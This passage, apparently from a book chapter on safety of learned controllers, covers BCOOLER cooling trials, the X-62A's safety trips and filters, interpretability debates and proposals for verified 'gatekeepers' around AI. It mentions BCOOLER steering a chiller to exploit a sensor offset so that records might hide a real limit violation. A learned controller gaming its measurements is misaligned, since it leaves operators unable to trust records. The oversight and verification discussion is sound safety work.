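In the live trials, Luo and colleagues set α to 1. A's temperature figure would then be 43.8, so A would pass, and its energy figure of 305 would make it the chosen command. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a command that only just passed would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit with α = 1 and about a 2% chance with α = 2. The real chance could be higher, because σ measures only how much the ten networks' forecasts differ. The networks all learned from the same data, so their forecasts can be close together and still be wrong.

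### Limits that facility managers could state

The plants' owners could tolerate small violations of the state limits, so a penalty seemed suitable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. A manager may know that the water should stay below 45 °F without knowing how much energy is worth using to avoid an extra degree. The team couldn't make the state limits hard constraints either, because nobody could guarantee what future measurements would be. With the forecast filter, managers only had to supply the limits.

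Luo and colleagues also chose to minimise energy use over a fixed period rather than maximise a discounted sum of future rewards, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

Even so, writing down the limits was difficult. Managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never needed a complete list of rules in mathematical form. One temperature limit was a nested formula with six other quantities, some of which changed over time. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left BCOOLER with no permitted command. At other times, the team noticed that Trane's rules were using commands that BCOOLER would have chosen but wasn't allowed to use. In both cases, the team worked with Trane to find the limits responsible and correct or relax them.

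### What the trials showed

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. The team excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with past performance, and Trane's rules were a fair baseline because engineers had tuned them for the project. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has fewer choices.

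BCOOLER kept to the state limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rule-based controller, which the managers already accepted. Luo and colleagues chart the results limit by limit and don't state an overall rate. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team later corrected those limits with Trane.

Getting this far took a lot of manual work. Choosing how many chillers to run was particularly hard, because a chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Turning one off safely required predicting whether the others could handle the load for the next two hours, but BCOOLER's forecasts covered only 15 minutes. The team wrote separate rules for this decision and used the networks for the rest.

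Early versions of the network also ignored the commands, so their forecasts were useless for comparing one command with another. Trane's rules had used nearly the same settings throughout the historical data, so a network could accurately forecast energy use in those data from the measurements alone.

The team discovered this by testing the network's forecasts against what engineers already knew. For example, plant records showed that two chillers use more energy than one when the cooling load is 200 tons (about 700 kW), but less when it is 800 tons. The team changed the number of chillers in the network's input, kept the other inputs the same, and checked whether the energy forecast moved in the right direction and by about the right amount. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships and used the average result as the main criterion for deploying a new network.

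To pass these tests, the team cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and let each group of forecasts use only those relevant to it. They also stopped training on data collected under Trane's rules, although they had about ten times as much of it as data collected under BCOOLER. They had no simulator and too little time to measure how much each change helped.

This kind of inspection was useful for a network that nobody can interpret, because it caught a fault that the usual accuracy measure had missed.

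One of BCOOLER's discoveries shows why engineers still have to check the sensors. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, and a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor's reading to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a sensible correction for a badly calibrated sensor, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. But if the main sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is at 47 °F and the records show no violation.

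### Handing control back

Trane's rules controlled the plant until an operator flipped a switch to hand control to BCOOLER. The plant returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. The team or Trane could also stop BCOOLER whenever they were uncomfortable with its actions. Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. While BCOOLER ran, the building's management system still checked each command and could change it.

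This is close to the simplex architecture, with Trane's rules as the backup controller. It works well because the backup can take over from almost any state the plant is likely to be in, and little goes wrong in the few minutes before the switch.

### Water treatment

More is at stake in water treatment than in cooling, because the wrong chemical dose could harm the people who drink the water. The Canadian company RL Core uses reinforcement learning to adjust water treatment plants. Its engineer Revan MacQueen describes an arrangement much like the one for cooling in *How do we ensure AI makes safe choices?* (2025), published by Amii, an Alberta research institute with ties to RL Core's founders. Before the controller goes live, the company works with operators to set hard limits on quantities such as pump speeds, chemical concentrations and the stress on equipment. The controller adjusts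 the process within those limits, and the operators stay in control of the plant.

The limit on pump speed is an action limit, but the limit on chemical concentration is a state limit, and Amii doesn't explain how the company enforces it.

MacQueen reports efficiency gains of 10–20% in some projects. This is the company's own figure, and no published comparison like BCOOLER's alternating-day test supports it. MacQueen also says plants will still need operators, because too many things can happen that the controller can't handle by itself.

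### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses to test experimental flight software. In December 2022, learned controllers flew it against simulated opponents in 12 flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. By September 2023, the total had reached 21 flights, and a learned controller had flown a mock dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the software learned to fight through billions of simulated runs rather than from human pilots.

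In the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the team built up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose encounters. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

The aircraft's main protection is a system of "safety trips" that is older than the learned controllers. According to The Air Current, the system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that things still look bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly get better. The safety pilots can also disconnect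 the software themselves.

When the school upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning in 2022, it left the safety trips unchanged. It classed every test as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than an ordinary F-16 flight, although Gray called the learned pilots "completely unproven robots". The aircraft again uses a simplex architecture, but its final backup is a person.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That doesn't show how often the automatic trips took over. Even if there had been no interventions in any of the 21 flights, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that interventions were needed in fewer than about one flight in seven. The flights also used several learned pilots, so they are not 21 tests of the same controller.

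Performance is harder to judge. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials refused to say who won, citing national security, but acknowledged gaps between the simulations and real flight.

### How new software reached the aircraft

Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to Defense One, engineers could load a new version while the aircraft waited to take off, and the pilots could switch between versions in the air.

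An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the safety trips for this pace. They let the team fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness questions. The approval covered the aircraft with its safety trips, whose limits stayed the same whichever network was flying.

Developers still tested each agent. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes three stages in *Autonomy for the World*: simulation, tests with the real aircraft hardware on the ground, and then supervised flight. In the air, the Test Pilot School judged whether an agent met its objectives while obeying the norms that human pilots follow in training fights. Its commandant, James Valpiani, told Defense One that this is what "trust" means in the programme. These accounts do not identify who had to approve a change or what result would have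 led them to refuse it.

In a later project, Lockheed Martin trained an agent to evade missiles, and students at the school flew it through more than 100 test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that engineers developed and tested updates within hours. The project also tried software that compares an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. This could be a valuable form of inspection, because an agent that stops behaving as it did in simulation has left the conditions in which engineers tested it. Lockheed Martin's announcement, the article's source, gives no figures for how well the comparison works.

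### A safety filter in flight

A safety trip takes control away completely, which ends the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a gentler filter on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot giving the commands. The filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and calculates h, the smallest safety margin that the aircraft would have during it. It then sends

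(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The number β sets how late the filter intervenes. If β is 1, the backup's share is 5% when h is 3, 37% when h is 1, and 100% when h is 0. The mixture stays safe because the backup has full control by the time the margin reaches zero.

The team completed 14 test points in five flights. The pilot tried to fly through an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and the edge of a permitted area, and the filter prevented it every time. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently as control shifted back and forth.

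The aircraft did not stay exactly within its acceleration limits of 0.2 to 4 g, where 1 g is normal gravity. The filter never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded that by a fraction of a g. Singletary and colleagues had limited the command because their simplified model implied that the aircraft would then respect the limit too, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way. They say a stricter cap or a better model would solve the problem.

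None of these flights used a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* had already reported in 2024 that a related filter could keep a network trained by reinforcement learning within its limits, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

### The flights of 2026

In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, an Air Force test pilot complained in 2025 that the X-62A's tests had not involved real sensors or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026, learned controllers flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft, making 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to D'Urso (2026) in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*.

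The school also tested rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by its user, which would make the aircraft more instructable. The official account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives no results for these rules.

*Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that tests have begun on more F-16s that learned controllers can fly. By October 2026, the Air Force had also received more than 30 proposals for X-62A tests in the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026). Safety pilots will stay on board.

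### From a cooling plant to a system that can kill

The cooling trials show that a learned controller can run real equipment for months and save energy within limits that operators set. Some of the methods should work equally well where a failure could kill people. In any plant, engineers can cap commands, check them on a second computer, start with a narrow operating range and test a network's forecasts against known facts about the plant.

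Other parts of the design depend on failures being mild. BCOOLER enforces its state limits with learned forecasts, which the owners could accept because a short violation did little harm. It also explores on the real plant and retrains every day. On an aircraft, daily retraining would spread the test hours across many versions of the controller, so they would not accumulate as evidence about any one version.

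The trials are also far too short to support a claim about rare disasters. BCOOLER ran each plant for about half of three months, or roughly 2,200 hours in total. Even if no serious failure occurred in that time and the controller had never changed, this would show only that serious failures happen less than about once in 700 hours, while the target for life-critical systems is once in a billion hours.

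Cooling plants also allow more time than the aircraft does. BCOOLER has up to a minute to choose a command, and an operator who dislikes the result can usually return to the old rules before anyone notices a change in temperature. A backup that needs a minute would be useless in a dogfight.

The X-62A is a better model for dangerous systems in this respect, because fixed limits with no learned parts trigger a takeover immediately. But its safety case still relies on a skilled pilot in the cockpit as the last safeguard. The Air Force intends to apply the lessons to uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside human pilots. Those aircraft will need an automatic backup that can recover from every state in which the limits might trip. The turning manoeuvre that Singletary and colleagues tested could be part of such a backup, but a pilot was on board during testing to take over if it failed.

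## The case for black-box controllers and the case against

The cooling plants and the X-62A ran on networks that nobody could read, with fixed limits around them and a conventional controller or a pilot ready to take over. Some researchers think engineers shouldn't use such networks in safety-critical systems if a readable controller would do. Others see the networks' better performance as a safety benefit in itself, and would rather focus on designing the limits.

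### Nusser's case for expert validation

Sebastian Nusser developed learning methods for safety-related systems at Siemens. In passages quoted by MIRI, Nusser's 2009 thesis, *Robust learning in safety-related domains*, argues that experts in the application must be able to validate a learned solution, because a wrong decision in such a system often can't be corrected afterwards. High accuracy on the available data is not enough, since nobody can prove that a black box will do well on every other combination of inputs.

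Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, give an example of a classifier with only two inputs. It separates the data acceptably, but its decision flips for no good reason in a region with no data. An engineer can see the flip on a plot. With twenty inputs, no such plot is possible, and such a flip is more likely and much harder to find.

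Their remedy is to build the classifier from submodels that each use only two or three inputs. Suppose it has to decide whether a pump may run, and must never approve an unsafe state. The method works like this:

1. Find the pair of inputs on which a submodel can approve the most safe states without approving any unsafe state in the data.
2. Set aside the states it approved, and train another submodel on the rest.
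3. Continue until further submodels bring no improvement.
4. In service, let the pump run if any submodel approves.

An expert can plot each submodel and look for approved regions that ought to be forbidden. If no plot contains one, the whole classifier is safe, so nobody has to picture all the inputs at once. In a test with 150 examples of one class and 100 of the protected class, the first submodel missed 53 of the 150, and adding the second reduced the misses to four. When Nusser and colleagues protected the other class instead, no pair of inputs was good enough, and they had to add an input computed from two of the originals. They report that the approach is used in automotive safety electronics.

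Proponents of inspectable models accept that complex models fit the available data better, but give up some accuracy for a model that experts can check. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if the experts notice the model's faults. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people approved many faulty specifications even though they had no trouble reading them.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

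Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that choosing an interpretable model usually sacrifices little accuracy. Simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, named quantities. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated.

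Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and number of past offences were about as accurate. Using more factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If each of 130 answers independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

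The three rules came from a program that minimises

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set to 0.01, a rule must correct at least 1% of the examples to be included. Finding the best possible list is hard, but the program did it for the Florida data in under a minute. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may use 200 where five would do. A bad result from one of them is therefore weak evidence of how good a readable model could be, including when a tree trained to copy a controller performs worse than that controller.

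Rudin regards explaining a black box afterwards as a poor substitute for using a readable model in the first place. If a readable model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it misrepresents the black box in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which those are. Even a model that always agrees may use different inputs. Journalists approximated COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, with a model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS used race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An engineer could similarly misidentify which sensor a controller relies on if two sensors in the plant normally rise and fall together.

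Rudin suggests two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an equally good interpretable model exists. The milder one would make developers report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. For example, a company selling a neural-network pump controller would have to publish the score of the best formula or decision tree it could find.

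All of this evidence comes from prediction tasks, but in control, small errors can build up because each command affects the states that follow. Rudin also concedes that readable models take more work and expertise to build, and that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. The argument applies best to plants with a modest number of named measurements, like the tank or a chiller, and is much weaker for a robot that works from camera images.

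### What networks have achieved in control

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne used a neural network to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion experiment that uses magnets to hold a very hot gas, or plasma, in place. The network, trained in simulation, commanded 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in various shapes and also held two separate plasmas at once. Conventional controllers could already hold a plasma, but engineers had to design and tune a set of them, so the network's main advantage was flexibility. A conventional controller still started each experiment and handed over to the network at a set time, and the machine could sustain a plasma for no more than about three seconds.

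Drone racing is better evidence of superior performance. The National Academies committee describes a 2023 system, trained by reinforcement learning, that improved on earlier control methods and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the track changed slightly, human champions easily beat the network. This is a nuisance for a racing team, which might lose a drone in a crash, but it would be a serious finding in a safety case because the problem could not be seen from the network's excellent score on one track.

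Robot arms now do delicate work from camera images, which none of the small trees and formulas could handle. In the 2026 experiments, the arms learned with a lot of help, both from automatic systems and from operators who could take over. However, readable programs that a language model wrote and an expert corrected beat large networks that turn images directly into movements, though the networks received no corrections.

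Driving is the hardest of these cases to assess, because cars share the road with people who never agreed to take part. Dickson (2024) observes in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that self-driving cars rely heavily on machine learning and have nothing like a formal guarantee that they will not crash. In an end-to-end design, a single network turns camera images into steering and braking, so engineers lose intermediate results, such as the estimated distance to the car ahead, that they could have compared with a second sensor. They can recover some of that protection by giving a separate safety filter its own sensors, but the filter must also recognise obstacles reliably.

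### When the less capable controller does more harm

The strongest reason to accept a black-box controller is that the alternative may hurt more people. Suppose a readable braking controller would cause 30 injuries in a million hours of driving, but engineers could read it and fix the faults behind 10 of them, leaving 20. If a black-box network would cause 12 injuries in the same time, choosing the readable controller would mean eight more injuries. If the network would cause 25, choosing the readable controller would mean five fewer. These numbers are invented, but this is the right comparison, and a controller's readability matters only for the injuries it prevents.

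People can also be worse off when nobody installs the better system. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan of a British research programme, Ammann warns that society's inability to check AI's work could lead to security incidents and leave useful applications unused because people don't trust them.

Both injury rates have to be known, though, and testing can't supply the rates for rare accidents. A higher average score doesn't show which controller is safer. The drone network scored better until the track changed, and a controller that saves energy every day may still flood the tank if the outlet clogs.

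### Forty thousand small controllers

Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of how much performance is lost by using a small controller. They fitted 15 kinds of smaller controller to imitate networks that others had already trained on 16 tasks. The 15 kinds were a linear rule, five sizes of decision tree, five sizes of oblique tree (whose tests combine several measurements), and four very small neural networks. They repeated this with different imitation methods and amounts of data, producing about 40,000 controllers.

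| Tasks | Measurements per state | Controllers fitted | How they compared with the original networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simple control tasks | 2 to 24 | About 35,000 | Almost always matched them |
| Four simulated robots | 8 to 17 | About 5,000 | Fell short on average, though some solved half-cheetah |
| Four Atari games, with objects listed by position | 20 to 452 | About 400 | Fell short on average; some solved Pong, none solved Seaquest |

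In the moon-landing task, controllers could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. In Pong, only fairly simple controllers succeeded. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can stop a controller from fitting accidental details of its training data.

No form of controller was best on every task. Small networks tended to earn the most reward on the simple control tasks, and trees tended to earn the most on the Atari games. The best compromise between reward and simplicity was a small network for the moon landing and a tree for Pong. An engineer therefore can't assume that a form chosen in advance will suit the plant. The number of measurements was the best single predictor of how simple a good controller could be. It accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for running time and 36% for program size in a statistical model of the results.

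Kohler and colleagues lowered some of the scores required to count a task as "solved", especially for the robots, because they found the usual ones too strict. Half-cheetah counted as solved at 3,000, while the network that Ringer and Tokic copied scored about 8,900. A small program that solves half-cheetah by this standard may still be far worse than a good network.

The failure on Seaquest also has more than one possible explanation. The small neural networks failed along with the trees, so the cause may have been size rather than readability. All the controllers were made by copying, and a direct search over programs might have found a good one that no copying method would reach. 400 attempts across four games is also a small sample.

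### What running time and program size miss

Kohler and colleagues rewrote every controller as a plain step-by-step program, then measured its running time and size instead of having people read it. Without that rewriting, small and large controllers of the same kind had almost the same running times because library code hid the difference.

The two measures can disagree. Trees were easier to follow than networks when judged by running time, which agrees with earlier user studies, but a compact network could score better than a tree when judged by size, as Lipton had argued. Kohler and colleagues also used a verifier to check 500 random questions per task, such as whether a lander near the ground could ever thrust downwards. Verification time for the networks fell steeply as they became simpler by either measure, so both measures give some indication of how easily software can inspect a network.

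They say less about people. One of the linear controllers, for a car that has to rock its way up a hill, computes three sums like

0.969p − 30.83v + 0.575,

where p is the position and v the velocity, and picks the command with the largest result. A processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them. A person needs far longer for the multiplication, so running time flatters formulas relative to trees. Size in bytes has the opposite sort of flaw, because it treats a helpful name as a cost. Replacing "s[0]" with "ball_height" makes a program longer and easier to read.

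The two measures also don't test whether a reader can spot unsafe behavior, which is the reason for reading the controller. Someone who can quickly work out the next pump rate may still not notice that the tank overflows when the outlet clogs.

### Muehlhauser's proposal and three doubts

In a 2013 post, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered the same trade-off for much more capable AI and set out what he took to be a common view. On this view, testing a black box gives some confidence, but a transparent system allows further checks, such as formal proof. Many of the most powerful methods, however, are among the least transparent. Reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, and above all in artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most intellectual work).

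If that view is right, Muehlhauser reasoned, people who want future AI to be safe should invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones clearer. The aim is to influence which technology matures first, because perfecting transparent AI would do little good once everyone depended on opaque AI.

Muehlhauser then raised three doubts about the common view, and later work on controllers bears on all of them.

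One doubt was about scale. A system of 200 logical rules may be clearer than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it is less obvious which is clearer when there are 100,000 of each. With the probabilities, one can at least look up the probability the network assigns to a given statement. The 9,757-node tree that controls half-cheetah suggests that this doubt was justified, since being a tree is not enough to make it readable.

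Muehlhauser also wondered whether categories such as "logic-based" predict transparency, since one can write the same model in more than one of them. The results from Kohler and colleagues support this doubt, because their ranking of trees and networks depends on the kind of reading one has in mind.

The remaining doubt is that much of a system's transparency may lie in the tools people use to inspect it. Muehlhauser mentions the Iranian airliner that the US Navy shot down in 1988, partly because of an unclear display. The evidence on specifications is mixed. Changing their format didn't help people judge them, but software that searches for examples seemed to help.

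One reader of MIRI's post proposed that two teams build the system separately and test each other's versions without seeing the source. The reader argued that reviewers who see comments and variable names learn what the code is supposed to do, and so skip tests they would otherwise have run. Another reader replied with the example of quicksort, a standard program for sorting lists. It is fast on a thousand random lists, so it passes the test, but certain rare lists make it extremely slow, and an attacker who has read the program can construct one. Blind testing is a sensible addition to reading the code, but on its own it would miss that fault.

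### An unreadable learner inside verified limits

Engineers can avoid much of this dispute by leaving the learner unreadable and proving something about what surrounds it. Safety filters do this, and so, less rigorously, did Google's decision to keep its cooling system within a narrow operating range. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, extend the idea to AI in general. A guaranteed safe system needs three things:

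- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check

The tank example has simple versions of all three. Its world model is x_next = x + u − 2, its specification is x ≤ 10, and its proof is a line of algebra showing that u ≤ 12 − x ensures x_next ≤ 10. As with the filter, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the AI.

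For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked set of driving rules as the specification, with a smaller core of rules that a backup system would keep to in an emergency. The world model would cover the car, the road, the weather and other people. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect to predict people accurately, so the model would include a range of things a driver might do, and the verifier would have to show that the car is safe for each of them. Onboard monitors would check that the model's assumptions still hold, and hand control to the backup system if they don't.

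A world model can be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what that costs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A tank controlled in one-minute steps goes through 525,600 steps in a year. If the chance of a modelling error is one in a million per step, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a year without an overflow. The real chance may be much higher, because many modelling errors are harmless. But to guarantee 99.9%, engineers would have to justify an error rate of about two in a billion per step.

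### What the critics dispute

One objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, is that even a small model with a few billion weights is far too large to verify. This is a fair point about the large networks that drive some robots, but it matters less for most plants. The control networks in the 2026 verification competition were tiny by comparison, and a filter's proof doesn't involve the learner's weights.

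The speaker's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a proof relative to a world model shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. The speaker would rather engineers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dickson illustrates the gap with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but their proofs did not cover parachutes, dust or a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson concludes that proofs will at best cover rough approximations of how AI behaves in the physical world, over short periods, and notes that structural engineers treat their calculations of whether a bridge will stand as estimates.

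Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. One commenter also accused Dickson of attacking the most extravagant proposals, such as proving arbitrary DNA harmless, and passing over modest ones, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make listed pathogens.

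In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe AI with the physicist Max Tegmark, replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems. He said they can design systems to be verifiable, let an untrusted AI propose a design along with its proof, and check the proof with a simple trusted program. A sceptic answered that this can show that a program does its own job, but that showing it can't damage any other system would require a description of every system it might affect.

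The sceptic's distinction explains why the proposal is more convincing for controllers than for a general-purpose assistant. A pump controller affects the world through one pump, so engineers can usually list what it can damage. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that writing specifications is routine in controller design but very difficult for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

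Omohundro also expected AI to make verification much faster and cheaper, and cited experts who predicted it would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. But better theorem proving doesn't establish whether the tank's outlet really drains 2 units, so the critics' main objection remains.

Britain's research agency ARIA has funded work on the proposal since 2024, with Dalrymple as its first programme director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine learning team because general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have the necessary skills anyway. The programme also widened its scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and other areas. According to Ammann, by May 2026 it had moved £18 million into verification tools and would start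 with cybersecurity. The original plan was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

### Disagreements about facts and about risk

Much of this argument is about questions that engineers could test. They can build both a readable controller and a network for a particular plant and see whether the readable one performs as well, as Rudin's milder rule would require. Researchers could test whether reading a controller helps by inserting faults into readable and unreadable controllers and counting how many each group of inspectors finds. Engineers can also check plant models against the records, at least for errors common enough to appear there.

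Other disagreements would remain even after all that measurement. Suppose engineers estimate that a readable controller fails three times per million hours, and are confident that it fails no more than four times. They estimate that a network fails only once per million hours, but can't rule out ten failures. Someone who wants the fewest expected failures will choose the network, while someone who has promised to stay below five will choose the readable controller. They agree on every number and differ only in how they treat uncertainty. More testing might narrow the range for the network, but it can't narrow it enough at the failure rates that aviation requires.

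The legal proposals reflect the same difference. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a medicine without them. That would permit an unreadable system with a good enough bound. Rudin's stricter rule bans black boxes only where a readable model does equally well, so in principle it doesn't reduce performance. It doesn't cover cases where the network performs better and nobody can bound its failures. Muehlhauser's common view covers those cases by putting reliability first, but the operator of a plant whose current controller causes accidents might reasonably disagree.

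Dalrymple and colleagues think that the public should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable and that specifications should then include that level. Rudin gives a reason not to leave the decision to vendors. The company that sells a black box profits from it, while someone else usually suffers when it is wrong.
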